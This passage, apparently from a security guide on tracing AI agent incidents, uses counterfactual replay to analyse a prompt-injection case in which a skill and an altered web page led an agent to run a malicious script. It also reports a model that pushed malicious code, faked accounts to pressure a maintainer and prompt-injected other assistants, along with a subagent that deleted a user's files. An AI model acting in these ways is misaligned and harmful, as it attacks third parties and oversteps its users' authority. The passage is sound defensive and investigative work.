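| Page only, skill text removed | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Skill only, page text removed | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Neither | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

If c3 required both the skill and the page, removing one at a time gives the right answer. Without the skill, the agent has no instruction to trust the page and nearly always installs the kit from the official package registry. Without the page, it has no script to run. Removing either would have prevented c3, so both were causes.

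The results in the last column could arise if the altered page gave a forceful order and the skill told the agent to install whatever the documentation site offered. The agent would follow the page's order even without the skill, and without the page it would guess the usual address for an installation script on that site and run what it found. Removing one text changes the count by only one or two runs, which could easily be chance. A team that removed only one text at a time would conclude that neither caused the command, and perhaps that the agent runs unknown scripts by habit. The bottom row rules out habit, because the agent never ran the command when both texts were missing.

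The leave-one-out formula fails in the same way. From these counts, the score is log(1/0.95), or about 0.05, for removing the skill and log(1/0.9), or about 0.11, for removing the page. Removing both gives a score of at least about 2, even if the true rate is as high as 14%, which is still consistent with zero out of 20 runs.

Philosophers call it overdetermination when several causes would each have been enough alone. Mueller, writing about components inside neural networks, argues that counterfactual tests systematically miss such causes, and that only testing combinations is guaranteed to find them. The same logic applies to texts in a model's context. Lewis noted in 1986 that counterfactual dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. So the script stopping when the team removes the page is good evidence that the page was a cause, but the script still running doesn't rule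 the page out.

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports the same failure when a context repeats its instructions. An attacker could exploit this by putting one order in both the skill and the page. Kim and colleagues discuss attackers who instead split one order between several texts. They found that the influence still tended to concentrate in the text that turned the preparation into a command. A leave-one-out test works better on split orders than on repeated ones, because each part of a split order is necessary and each copy of a repeated order is dispensable. Kim and colleagues leave tests that remove several texts at once to future work.

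AttriGuard is better suited to this case because it weakens all tool results at once. If the skill arrived as a tool result, both texts would be weakened together and c3 would probably disappear. The test would show that outside content drove the command, but not which text was responsible. AgentSentry cleans only the part of the context it has selected for replay. If the skill's text lay outside that part, the agent could still run the script after the cleaning, and the main test would raise no alarm.

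Testing every combination soon takes too many runs, since *n* texts have 2ⁿ combinations. Ten texts would need 1,024 contexts, or more than 20,000 runs at 20 runs each. The team can instead test the full context, the context with all the suspect texts removed, and then each text added back alone and each removed alone from the full context. Ten texts then need 22 contexts. These tests reveal any text that is enough alone to cause the command and any text that the command depends on. They would miss a case in which any two of three texts are enough, so the team may still need to test a few pairs that looked suspicious in the transcript. Shapley values are another way to divide influence among texts that work together.

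The possible causes should include more than the latest web page. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) labels one primary cause and a chain of further steps for each action in its benchmark. In its examples, the primary cause may be a note in the agent's memory, a poisoned skill or an instruction from the user. In one case, earlier messages build a pretext before the user's instruction leads the agent to access login details. Naming a single primary cause makes such cases easier to score, but neither set of results in the table above has a single primary cause. The team would do better to report which combinations of texts led to the script.

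The table also shows only the skill's direct influence on c3, because every row starts after the agent has fetched the page. The skill had already affected the run by supplying the address for c2. To measure that earlier effect, the team has to repeat the test one step earlier, with and without the skill, and see whether the agent still fetches a page from that owner.

If the agent does not fetch the page without the skill, the fetch depends on the skill, and in the first set of results the script also depends on the page. Mueller warns that this does not show that no script would have run without the skill, using an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, yet the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, without the skill, the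 agent might have searched for the design kit itself, landed on a different page and run another unknown script. The team can find out only by letting the agent continue from the changed step.

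## Can the run be replayed to find the deciding step?

Rerunning the agent from a changed step takes a model, an isolated machine and many repetitions. Reading the transcript takes much less work, so the team may first want to know how often a reader finds the deciding step.

### How well readers find the step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and marked the responsible agent and step for each failure. At best, the models named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

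Researchers still quote the 14% figure from the Who&When benchmark, but it comes from models that are long out of date. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* reports that its AgentRx tool located the failure 23.6 percentage points more often than earlier prompting methods. *AgentRx* (2026) also uses different test data, consisting of 170 failed runs, each labelled with the first failure from which the agent could not recover.

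When someone labels the deciding step by reading a log, the label is that reader's opinion. *Who&When Pro* (2026) gets its labels by experiment. It replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, inserts one error there and lets the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the data for training, *Who&When Pro* kept a run only if the error turned success into failure. The dataset contains 12,326 failed runs from 26 existing benchmarks, with 18 types of error. *Who&When Pro* also tested how models read these runs and found systematic patterns across model families and across text, images and video.

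Each of these failures has one planted mistake, but the worked case has none, because the agent followed its instructions at every step. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, a benchmark with real attack runs, is closer to the worked case. In one group of 114 of its runs, the main cause came on average about four positions before the harmful action, so blaming the step where the harm became visible would often be wrong.

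Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone who labels a finished transcript cannot separate what caused the failure from what merely happened alongside it. They want investigators to restore the agent to a point in the middle of the run, change one thing in its history, and let it continue.

### Redrawing a step

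Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, does this by treating a run as a structural causal model. CausalTrace, which also builds such a model, calculates its answers from the graph, whereas Shah's system reruns the agent. It represents a run as

τ = [*s*₀, (*a*₁, *o*₁), (*a*₂, *o*₂), …, (*a*ₙ, *o*ₙ), *y*].

Here *a*ₖ is the action the agent chose at step *k*, *o*ₖ is the tool result that came back, and *y* is the outcome's score, from 0 to 1. The model chose *a*ₖ based on everything in its context at that step, which Shah calls the state *s*ₖ. In the worked case, c2 is one step, with the fetch as its action and the altered page as its result, and *y* is 1 if the agent runs the script from that page and 0 otherwise.

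An intervention changes one part of the run, after which the agent decides everything that follows afresh. The system offers five.

| Intervention | What changes | In the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the action | Nothing, except that the model chooses again from the same context | The agent chooses again what to do after loading the skill |
| Force an action | The action at one step | The agent installs the kit from the official registry |
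| Replace the result | What a tool returned | The fetch brings back the genuine documentation |
| Edit the history | Any earlier text in the context | The skill no longer ranks the page above the model's knowledge |
| Swap the model | The model, from that step onwards | Another vendor's model takes over after c1 |

The test of the skill and the page at c3 involved editing the history or replacing a result, then examining a single decision. Redrawing leaves the text unchanged and samples the model's action again. Because the same context can lead the model to different actions, this shows how much depended on its choice at that step.

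To test step *k*, the system keeps the recorded actions before it, has the model choose again at *k*, and lets the agent run to the end. It repeats this many times and calculates the share of runs that end badly, with a confidence interval. However, redrawing an early step also redraws every later one, so a step with no influence can appear to matter. Suppose the agent's opening remark had no influence, but a later choice could have gone either way. Some runs would still end well after the remark was redrawn, because the agent would make the later choice again too.

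Shah therefore defines the deciding step as the latest step where redrawing still changes the outcome by more than chance can explain. In one of Shah's examples, a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Redrawing the step that issues the refund changes nothing, because the agent had already decided to issue it.

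### The deciding step in the worked case

Suppose the team has the full context for each step, which some agents don't keep, and resamples c1, c2 and c3 twenty times each. The counts below are invented.

| Step redrawn | Runs that end with the script running | 95% confidence interval | Does redrawing change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1, loading the skill | 8 of 20 | 22–61% | Yes |
| c2, fetching the page | 11 of 20 | 34–74% | Yes |
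| c3, running the command | 20 of 20 | 84–100% | No sign of it |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual textbook one for small samples and for shares near 0 or 100%. The original run ended with the script running. When c2 was redrawn, the script did not run in 9 runs, for example because the agent installed the kit from the official registry without opening the documentation. When c3 was redrawn, the script always ran. The deciding step is therefore c2, the latest step where redrawing changed the outcome.

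Redrawing c1 rescued 12 runs and redrawing c2 rescued 9, but this difference doesn't show that loading the skill mattered more, because each new run from c1 also included a new choice at c2. If the agent had loaded the skill again every time, redrawing c2 alone would still have left about 11 of the 20 runs ending with the script. Chance could easily explain the difference between 11 and the 8 observed.

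The answer depends on how the deciding step is defined. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Who&When defines it as the earliest step whose correction would have changed the outcome. In the worked case that is c1, because an agent that never loaded the skill would not have received the link. Shah's rule finds the last step where the agent might still have avoided the harm, which here is c2. A team needs c1 to decide which skill to remove, but c2 is more useful for deciding where to put a control. By c3 the agent ran the script every time, and only something outside the model could have stopped it. At c2, a list of approved documentation sites would have worked.

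These results depend on running the replay, like a detonation, against a local copy of the page the agent received on 16 June, not the live page. If the replay used the live link after the owner had restored the genuine documentation, no redraw of c1 or c2 would end with the malicious script. The rule would still point to c2, because c3 starts with the recorded page in its context. But the team would conclude that any second attempt at c2 would have been safe, when about half would have failed. The live link could also deliver a new and worse script.

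A redrawn agent may also request something nobody recorded, such as a page it found through a search. Suppose this happened in 3 of the 9 runs that redrawing c2 seemed to make safe. The team can count those 3 runs once as safe and once as harmful. Counting them as harmful, the worst case, gives 14 harmful runs out of 20, with an interval of 48% to 85%, and c2 is still the deciding step. If the two counts gave different answers, the team would have to report that the replay could not settle the question.

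The rule's answer can depend on the number of redraws. Suppose the agent would refuse the script at c3 in 2% of attempts. Twenty redraws have about a two in three chance of showing no refusals, in which case the rule would select c2. A thousand redraws would show about twenty refusals, enough to rule out chance, and the rule would select c3 instead. The team should decide beforehand how large an effect must be to count. Ten percentage points might be reasonable for an incident like this one.

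### Steps that fail only together

Redrawing one step at a time works poorly when the harm needs two bad choices. Getting either one right would have kept the agent safe, so each step can look fully responsible, and their separate effects can add up to more than the total effect. Shah's system therefore also calculates Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint result among the players who produced it.

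Let *v*(*S*) be the share of runs that are harmful when the steps in the set *S* are fixed to their recorded actions and the model resamples all the others. A step's Shapley value is the average increase in *v* when that step is fixed, taken over all possible orders of fixing the steps one at a time. The values add up to the difference in *v* between fixing every step and fixing none.

Shah tested this on an artificial run with three steps, in which the outcome is bad only if two of them go wrong. If each of those two goes wrong with probability *q* when redrawn, the probability of a bad outcome is *q*² when neither is held fixed, *q* when one is, and 1 when both are. Each step's value is then the average of *q* − *q*² and 1 − *q*, which is (1 − *q*²)/2. Shah's exact total of 0.91 corresponds to *q* = 0.3 and a value of 0.455 for each step. The system estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and about 0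 for the irrelevant third step. Redrawing single steps gives effects of 0.91 for the earlier step and 0.70 for the later one, which add up to 1.61, more than the exact total of 0.91.

Shapley values can mislead in the worked case. Three of the values of *v* follow from the table of redraws: 0.40 with nothing fixed, 0.55 with c1 fixed, and 1 with c1 and c2 fixed. A fourth, 0.90 with only c2 fixed, assumes that the script runs in 18 of 20 attempts when the agent redraws c1 but still has to fetch the page. Fixing c3 always gives 1, because c3 is running the script. The Shapley values are then about 0.07 for c1, 0.24 for c2 and 0.29 for c3. The largest share goes to the step that only carried out the decision, an error Shah warns against with the refund example. If the team leaves c3 out and divides the harm between c1 and c2, c1 gets 0.125 and c2 gets 0.475.

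The number of possible sets doubles with each step, so Shah's system samples orders at random within a fixed budget. It has been validated only on artificial causal models with known answers, including a three-step model where it correctly found the middle step. The refund demonstration uses simulated tools, and tools with real side effects are outside the system's scope. These tests show that the arithmetic works, but not that the method finds the right step in a real incident, where nobody knows the answer beforehand.

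### Replacing a step with a better one

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a better choice at a step would have saved the run. A language model reads the failed step and the feedback on the failure, then proposes three small corrections. The system tries each one and recomputes the later steps. A step gets a responsibility score of 1 if any correction makes the run succeed, and 0 otherwise.

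CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%, on tasks in mathematics, programming, question answering and medical research on the web. Only the programming tasks had software that could execute the corrected run. For the other tasks, which account for 354 of the 555 repairs, a model predicted whether the correction would have worked.

The score suits debugging better than forensics. In the worked case, a corrected c3 would install the design kit from the official registry, a corrected c2 would open Google's own documentation, and a corrected c1 would use another skill. All three would probably score 1. Almost any step before a failure could have gone better, so developers can use the score to find where they could repair the agent, but not where this run went wrong. The corrections also come from a model with access to the run's outcome, which the agent did not have when it acted.

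### Does the replay match the run?

All of these methods assume that the replay behaves like the original, but it may not. The AttriGuard tests showed that a provider's model may answer the same request differently even with its randomness turned off. One cause is that computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. The provider's hardware changes that order depending on how many customers' requests it processes together. A tiny difference can change one word, and then everything after it may differ. Some current models do not let the customer turn the randomness off. Shah found that a model running locally, with a fixed random seed and one request at a time, did replay exactly.

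Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent three identical requests, with the same seed, to a model that another company hosted, and none of the four resulting pairs of replies matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Four pairs are too few to estimate how often replies differ, but they show why a company should test its own provider before it relies on exact repetition.

The software around the model can also vary between runs. OpenClaw may store the same reminder in different places. An investigator who compares the disk after a replay with a copy of the employee's disk could therefore find differences unrelated to the attack.

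A subtler problem appears when the replays agree with one another. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 mid-task snapshots of a simulated environment for testing agents and checked by hash that each restored copy was identical to its snapshot. Then they made the simulated tools fail at random, in 5% or 20% of calls, and compared what happened next in five restored copies and in the original run. A fixed script made all the choices, so no language model added variation.

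The five copies matched one another in all 24 states. They differed from the original run in 9 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one.

The copies went wrong because of how the random failures were generated. A program draws its random numbers from a sequence that the seed determines. The original run had already used part of the sequence, but the snapshot did not record how far it had got. Every copy started again at the beginning, so all five made the same mistake. When the researchers saved the position as well, every copy matched the original. Repeating all the recorded steps from the start also rebuilt all 24 states correctly.

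In the worked case, 20 matching results after c3 would show that the replay is consistent, but not that it reproduces what happened on 16 June. If the team had accidentally left a memory file out of the rebuilt context, it would be missing from all 20 replays.

The differences never changed the final result in this experiment, because the script kept retrying until each call succeeded. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences would change a language model's behaviour. They point out that a check of final results alone would have missed the differences.

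The proposed remedy is a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement that investigators report with every attribution. Before changing anything, they restore the saved state, let the agent continue with its history unedited, and compare the result with a separate reference run, which can be the live run or one rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps. Claims about one exact sequence of events need an exact match, while claims about how often something happens need the replay and the live agent to produce it at similar rates, within a margin fixed beforehand.

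Pakhomov and Nijkamp write that none of the replay methods they examined, including Shah's system, CausalFlow and Who&When Pro, reports such a certificate. Shah's system comes closest because it is meant to report how often a replayed step matches the recorded one, but the paper gives no number.

A security team has a harder task than a laboratory because its live run happened only once. If the agent fetches the page in 11 of 20 redraws of c2, the original fetch may have had about an even chance of happening, or the replay may be missing something that made it more likely. The team can't tell which from one transcript. It can take the harmless copy of the worked case that it used to test its records, run it live many times, and compare the results with runs restored from a snapshot. If the true rate is near one half, 200 runs of each kind would be enough to detect a difference of about ten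 percentage points, and 50 of each a difference of about twenty. This comparison tests the replay equipment but not the context the team has rebuilt for 16 June.

Editing the history can also have side effects that could be mistaken for evidence. Removing a long page makes the context much shorter, which might change the model's behaviour regardless of what the page contained. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore list filler text of the same length among the changes worth testing. They also list keeping a text identical but attributing it to a different source. They cite an experiment in which models corrected the same false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it came from a user, a tool or a memory instead of their own earlier reasoning. In the worked case, the team could move the page's installation instructions into the employee's message. If the agent then ran the script no more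 often than before, it had been giving the page about as much weight as the user.

### A replay of a real incident

The best-documented replay of a real event comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July, during a routine test of hacking skills. As in the worked case, the alert came from the end of the chain.

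The most serious behaviour came from Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. AISI had asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other people's coding assistants with a prompt injection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

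No attacker had compromised this agent. Its legitimate operator gave it the task, and the model wrote the malicious instructions itself. An investigator tracing those instructions through a provenance graph would end at the model's own reasoning and find no poisoned page or skill to remove. During the incident, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. AISI wanted to know whether that mistake explained the attack.

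Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They produced a compaction summary of the session up to just before the model submitted the malicious code. They then inserted up to 16 statements saying or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the model was on the real internet. The model continued for up to 50 turns while another model, without internet access, generated realistic tool results based on the original records. In Shah's terms, the researchers edited the history and let the agent run forward.

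The researchers ran 25 attempts for each number of added statements. Correcting the facts about the maintainer made no visible difference, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 attempts even with all 16 statements added. Adding a section that told it not to attack made a large difference, though it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 30%.

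That is strong evidence that better information in the summary would not have stopped the attack from that point on. It is weaker evidence about the model's belief, because Mythos 5 sometimes kept stating that the maintainer was simulated after the summary had said otherwise. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that would let the attack continue. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers have such a file.

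The researchers also gave the model the same edited summaries and asked whether attacking would harm a real person. After about four added statements it usually said yes, yet it still attacked when it continued the task. An investigator who only questioned the agent would have wrongly predicted that it would not attack.

Swapping the model changed the result considerably. The attack continued in 42% of 2,250 replays across ten models, but never with Claude Opus 5.5. When Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of its replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The situation alone did not produce the attack, so something about Mythos 5 must have contributed. The better results of the later models are harder to interpret, because their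 reasoning more often suggests that their conduct may be under test.

Any replay is less reliable if the model recognises it, because the model may then behave better than it did in the incident, or worse because it treats its actions as having no real consequences. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it was too aware of being in a simulation. In their broader set of 100 invented scenarios, it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

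The researchers also deliberately changed the wording of the replay. The software's automatic summary contained words such as "persona" and "sim", which wrongly suggested that real people were part of the exercise, and the researchers replaced these with neutral words in every experiment. Mythos 5 attacked anyway, so it did not need those words to continue, but the replays do not show how much they had contributed in the original run.

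These runs also do not locate the deciding step, because they all start when the model was about to submit the code, and that step may have come much earlier. The live figure of nine runs out of 43 cannot serve as a reference, because it counts any unsanctioned action from the beginning of a run. A live reference from the same point would have required letting the model attack the maintainer again.

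AISI and Anthropic also had the model's complete reasoning, which an ordinary customer would not get. Adding facts in steps does not require that reasoning, and a company could use this method in the worked case. The team would restore the context just before c3 and add one fact at a time: first that the documentation address does not belong to Google, then that the page changed a few days earlier, then that the script comes from an unknown server. If the agent stopped after the first fact, a fetch-tool warning about unfamiliar domains might have prevented the incident. If it still ran the script after all three, such warnings would probably not have helped, and the company would need a control that blocks the command itself.

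## Did the user authorise the action?

Finding that the page caused c3 doesn't settle whether the employee had authorised it, because outside text shapes many actions that users want. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent looks the number up with a banking tool. Without the tool's result there would be no transfer, so a test that removes the result will identify it as a cause. But the user chose Alice, and the tool only supplied her account number. If a malicious text had made the agent pay Mallory instead, removing that text would also have stopped the payment, so the test would have identified it as a cause too.

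### What the causal signals respond to

Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases to separate the two questions, covering four kinds of action: sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to a Slack workspace. Each case has one version where the user's request contains a needed value, such as the account number, and another where a legitimate tool returns it. The user's permission, the action and its intended effect are the same in both. The researchers scored both versions with a calculation modelled on CausalArmor's, which compares how much the request and the outside text each support the action.

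When the value came from the tool, the score moved towards "attack" in all 24 cases, with both Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B as scorers. At a margin of zero, the verdict changed from harmless to suspicious in 20 cases for Llama and 18 for Gemma. The researchers then made the action itself unauthorised, for example by changing the payee from Alice to Mallory.

| Change | Average shift towards "attack", Llama | Average shift towards "attack", Gemma |
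|---|---|---|
| The value comes from a tool; the action stays authorised | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| The action becomes unauthorised | 0.53 | 0.46 |

Unauthorised actions scored worse on average than authorised ones, but the harmless change affected the score about twice as much as the attacks did. This pattern was less consistent with Gemma, where the harmless change had the larger effect in only 14 of the 24 cases. No cut-off cleanly separated authorised from unauthorised actions. A cut-off that flagged no authorised actions caught 12 of 48 unauthorised ones with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma.

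AttriGuard, which reruns a step with the outside text weakened, did no better at telling authorised actions from unauthorised ones. It blocked 113 of 240 authorised actions (47.1%) and 87 of 240 unauthorised ones (36.3%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from 36.3 percentage points fewer blocks for unauthorised actions to 14.6 points more. Because the interval includes zero, there isn't clear evidence that AttriGuard treated either group more strictly.

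This happens because of the order of its checks. Calls that the rerun reproduced exactly passed without review, including 138 unauthorised calls and 70 authorised ones. The model that reviews changed arguments blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls it received and 66% of the authorised ones, but it received fewer unauthorised calls than authorised ones. Ahad and colleagues did not establish why the rerun reproduced unauthorised calls so often.

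### How the two defences can answer

He et al., who built AttriGuard, exclude what they call pure explicit delegation from their claims. For example, if a user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, an attacker who can edit the file only has to add an item. Looking up Alice's account number is not pure delegation, because the tool supplies a fact and the user still chooses the recipient. AttriGuard's rewriting is meant to preserve facts, so in principle the transfer should survive the test. He et al. concede that attribution alone cannot verify delegated content, and suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it.

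AttriGuard also performed better when the agent could carry on after a block. Ahad and colleagues ran 14 tasks repeatedly with a conflicting instruction in the outside text. The unauthorised result occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 with it. After 12 of 13 blocks on unauthorised actions, the agent went on to do what the user had asked. AttriGuard blocked an authorised action in nine runs, and none of them produced the authorised result.

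CausalArmor's designers can reply that when an action is flagged, the system cleans the text and has the agent choose again rather than blocking the action. According to Kim and colleagues, the cleaning model receives the user's request and a description of the proposed tool, which should help it remove instructions and keep facts. Alice would still get the money if the cleaning left the account number in place. Ahad and colleagues found that their version started this process in 18 of 26 harmless decisions, adding about 2.4 seconds each time, but they did not show that any of those tasks failed.

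They could not obtain CausalArmor's code and rebuilt the method from the published paper, so their results test the idea more than Google's implementation. The results cast doubt on Kim and colleagues' premise that the user's request is the main support for a privileged action in harmless runs. In 29 harmless decisions from ordinary benchmark tasks, this was true 75% of the time when the user had supplied the needed value, and 17% of the time when the agent had to look it up. The sample is small, but much of what people use agents for involves looking things up.

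A high score for an outside text is a reason for the team to read that text. The team then compares the action's effect with the request, and can list what the user specified and what the user left open. In the payment example, the user specified the recipient and left the account number open, so the team checks whether the number belongs to Alice. An attacker who had altered the bank's contact list could have put Mallory's number under Alice's name. The transfer would then match the wording of the request, but the user would not have authorised it.

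A finished task is also poor evidence that the user authorised the agent's actions. Among 420 live runs, Ahad and colleagues found 13 that passed the benchmark's check for success even though the agent had not preserved the effect the user authorised. The employee in the worked case may well have received a good landing page, but that would not show that they authorised what the agent did.

### Placing c1, c2 and c3 on a scale

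*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* offers a scale for the user's part in each action. The user may have directly instructed the action, the agent may have derived it from an ambiguous instruction or started it on its own, or the evidence may be indeterminate.

Before using the scale, the team has to confirm who sent the message u. OpenClaw accepts requests through chat services, and for Telegram it stores the sender's name, handle and user ID with the message. The study cites laboratory experiments in which OpenClaw agents obeyed people who were not their owners, so a message may not have come from the employee.

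| Step | Place on the scale | Source of the instruction | Does the request cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1, loading the skill | Derived | The request, which named no skill | Yes |
| c2, fetching the page | Derived | The skill | Probably, since reading documentation is part of the work |
| c3, running the script | None of the four fits | The altered page, which the skill ranked above the model's knowledge | Installing the design kit, arguably; running a stranger's program, no |

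If the employee had typed the skill's name, c1 would count as directly instructed. None of the scale's entries fits c3, which would be better described by a fifth, "instructed by an untrusted source". "Started by the agent" would suggest that the agent came up with the script, and "indeterminate" would suggest that evidence is missing, when the team knows exactly which page supplied the command. "Started by the agent" would be right if the agent had run unknown scripts in tests without either text, and "indeterminate" would be right if nobody had kept the page. The scale doesn't apply to the effect e, because the script sent the address without the model.

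Most of what an agent does is "derived", and vendors intend this. OpenAI expects its models to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. This suggests that the more a derived step changes outside the conversation, the more clearly the request should cover it. Fetching a page changes little, so the request can cover it less clearly than running a program with the employee's permissions, which can change almost anything on the laptop.

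An action can go beyond what the user authorised even when there is no attacker. *Agent Authorization Boundaries in Incident Response* (2026), a guide by the consultancy RockCyber, describes a July 2026 incident in which a user asked Codex to clean up one project directory and a subagent issued a command that deleted most of the user's home directory. No malicious page was involved. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system, which the request had never authorised.

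The user's limits can also get lost when one agent hands work to another. RockCyber cites MasDrift, a benchmark of 600 harmless tasks, in which agents under a single coordinator took unauthorised actions in 2.7% of cases with one level of hierarchy and 19.8% with three. The rate was below 1% in networks of equal agents. Checking each pending call against the user's original request reduced unauthorised actions with every model tested, and lowered the share of completed tasks by only 1.6 percentage points. If a subagent had run c3, investigators should likewise compare c3 with the employee's own words at u, not with the main agent's paraphrase.

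### Does installing a skill authorise what it later fetches?

The employee installed the skill on 5 June and nobody asked the employee anything on 16 June, so the argument that the employee authorised the action depends largely on the installation.

One can reasonably argue that the employee authorised the action by installing a stranger's skill. The skill's file contained open instructions for the agent to follow outside documentation and install a kit with little user involvement, and the employee could have read them. People accept a similar arrangement when they install a program that updates itself. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* quotes Anthropic's advice to use skills only from trusted sources, because a malicious one can have Claude run code that doesn't match its "stated purpose". Anthropic also warns that such a skill may direct Claude to send data out.

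The opposing argument starts from the same warning, that code can fail to match a skill's stated purpose. If so, the purpose marks the limit of what the user agreed to. This skill's purpose was to build landing pages with a Google tool, and the link only looked like Google's. A program that updates itself usually checks that the update carries its maker's digital signature, but nothing verified that the documentation page came from Google or that its text was unchanged. The altered page did not exist on 5 June, so the employee could not have agreed to it. Many people who installed the cloned Paperclip skills did so before the attackers added malicious code, so they could not have agreed to that code either. Zenity Labs counted more than 1.7 million installs across that family by 2 August, though this is not a count of separate users.

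Rules for how models should treat outside text don't settle the dispute. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, gives each instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. An early version, quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, ranked the platform first, then the developer, the user and tools. It required models to treat instructions inside tool outputs as information, so under that version the page had no authority to order anything. Later versions let an instruction with authority delegate some of it to tool outputs, which raises the question of whether the skill had any to delegate.

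The most defensible answer is that the skill could pass on no more authority than the employee had given it. The employee wanted a landing page and had installed a skill that advertised a particular kit. That authorised fetching the documentation and installing the kit, but not whatever else the page's owner chose to add, and certainly not e. The employee took a risk by installing the skill without reading it, but that did not authorise the harm. Security controls have to be stricter than this limit on authority. The Hacker News advises defenders to assume that any outside instruction an agent fetches runs with all the agent's access.

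Sometimes no person installed the skill. According to a SiliconANGLE article about AIR's product, coding agents pick up outside skills on their own, and security teams rarely see which ones. In that case, the argument from consent no longer applies, and the installation is another action to trace and place on the scale.

### Why the logs name the employee

Every process runs under an account, normally inherited from the process that started it. The operating system therefore recorded the employee's account for the agent, the shell and the script. That record is correct, but it shows whose permissions applied, not who composed the command.

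Online services work in much the same way. An agent usually reaches them with a stored credential, such as a key or an OAuth token, which lets a program act on somebody's account without the password. If the agent uses the employee's token to send an email, the mail service records the employee's account, just as it would for a thief who had copied the token. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* found keys and tokens among OpenClaw's files, where a script like the one at c3 could read them. The team should therefore also be suspicious of later activity under the employee's name.

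Companies can make these records more informative by giving the agent its own identity. If the agent had a separate account on the laptop, the endpoint alert for c3 would list the agent, and the script could open only the files that account could open. But if several employees share the agent, the log no longer shows whose request it was carrying out.

RFC 8693, the standard for exchanging OAuth tokens, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, a service cannot tell the agent from the employee. Under delegation, the token identifies the employee as its subject and the agent as the current actor, in a field called "act". These fields can be nested, so a token used by a subagent can also list the main agent. The standard requires services to base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor. Earlier actors are included only for information, but they give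 an investigator a record of who handed work to whom.

| How the agent gets access | Whom the log identifies | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's own account | The employee | Whether a person or an agent acted |
| An account for the agent | The agent | Which employee asked, if several share it |
| A delegated token | Both | Which request led to the action, and whether it covered it |

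To fill the last gap, the company has to store the request's identifier, such as msg-0141, with each action. RockCyber recommends signed records, created outside the model, that tie every action to the policy and the delegation that permitted it. Delegated tokens help only with services that accept them, and c3 was a local command, so the worked case also needs a separate account on the laptop.

RockCyber argues that revoking an agent's credentials often achieves nothing, because the agent had used them within their permitted scope. That fits the Codex deletion. In the worked case, the team should replace the employee's credentials anyway, since the script may have copied them. An agent's name in the log does not clear the employee. Someone could ask an agent to copy a customer list and later blame the software, and only the transcript would show the request.

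### What to tell the employee and the employer

The team can tell the employee that the agent ran the command using the employee's account, and that the request for a landing page did not cover sending an address to a stranger. It should explain that the logs show the employee's name because of how the company set up the agent. It should also say which data the script took, or admit that it can't tell. The employee played some part, because the skill installed on 5 June supplied the link. But the page was genuine that day, and a marketer had little chance of spotting the false address.

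The employer needs the same facts, and should also know that its own settings let the agent install software without asking, with the full permissions of a person's account. None of these facts shows who was negligent. Legal liability depends on the law, the employment contract and the vendors' terms, so a log isn't enough to determine it.

The report's wording matters because a manager may read only the summary. "The employee ran a malicious script" is false as most readers would understand it. "The agent, using the employee's account, ran a script that an outside page told it to run" is accurate if the counterfactual tests support it. The report should say "approved" only if a record shows that someone approved that call, and it should state what the approval prompt displayed. If the prompt displayed a long command and a web address containing the product's name, the approval would show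 that the employee let the command run, but not that they understood it.

The assessment would change if the employee had written "install whatever the documentation asks for". That instruction comes close to the explicit delegation that He and colleagues exclude, and the team would have to report that the request covered running an installation script from the page. The request still would not cover a script that sent the employee's address to a stranger.

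## Were other users affected in the same way?

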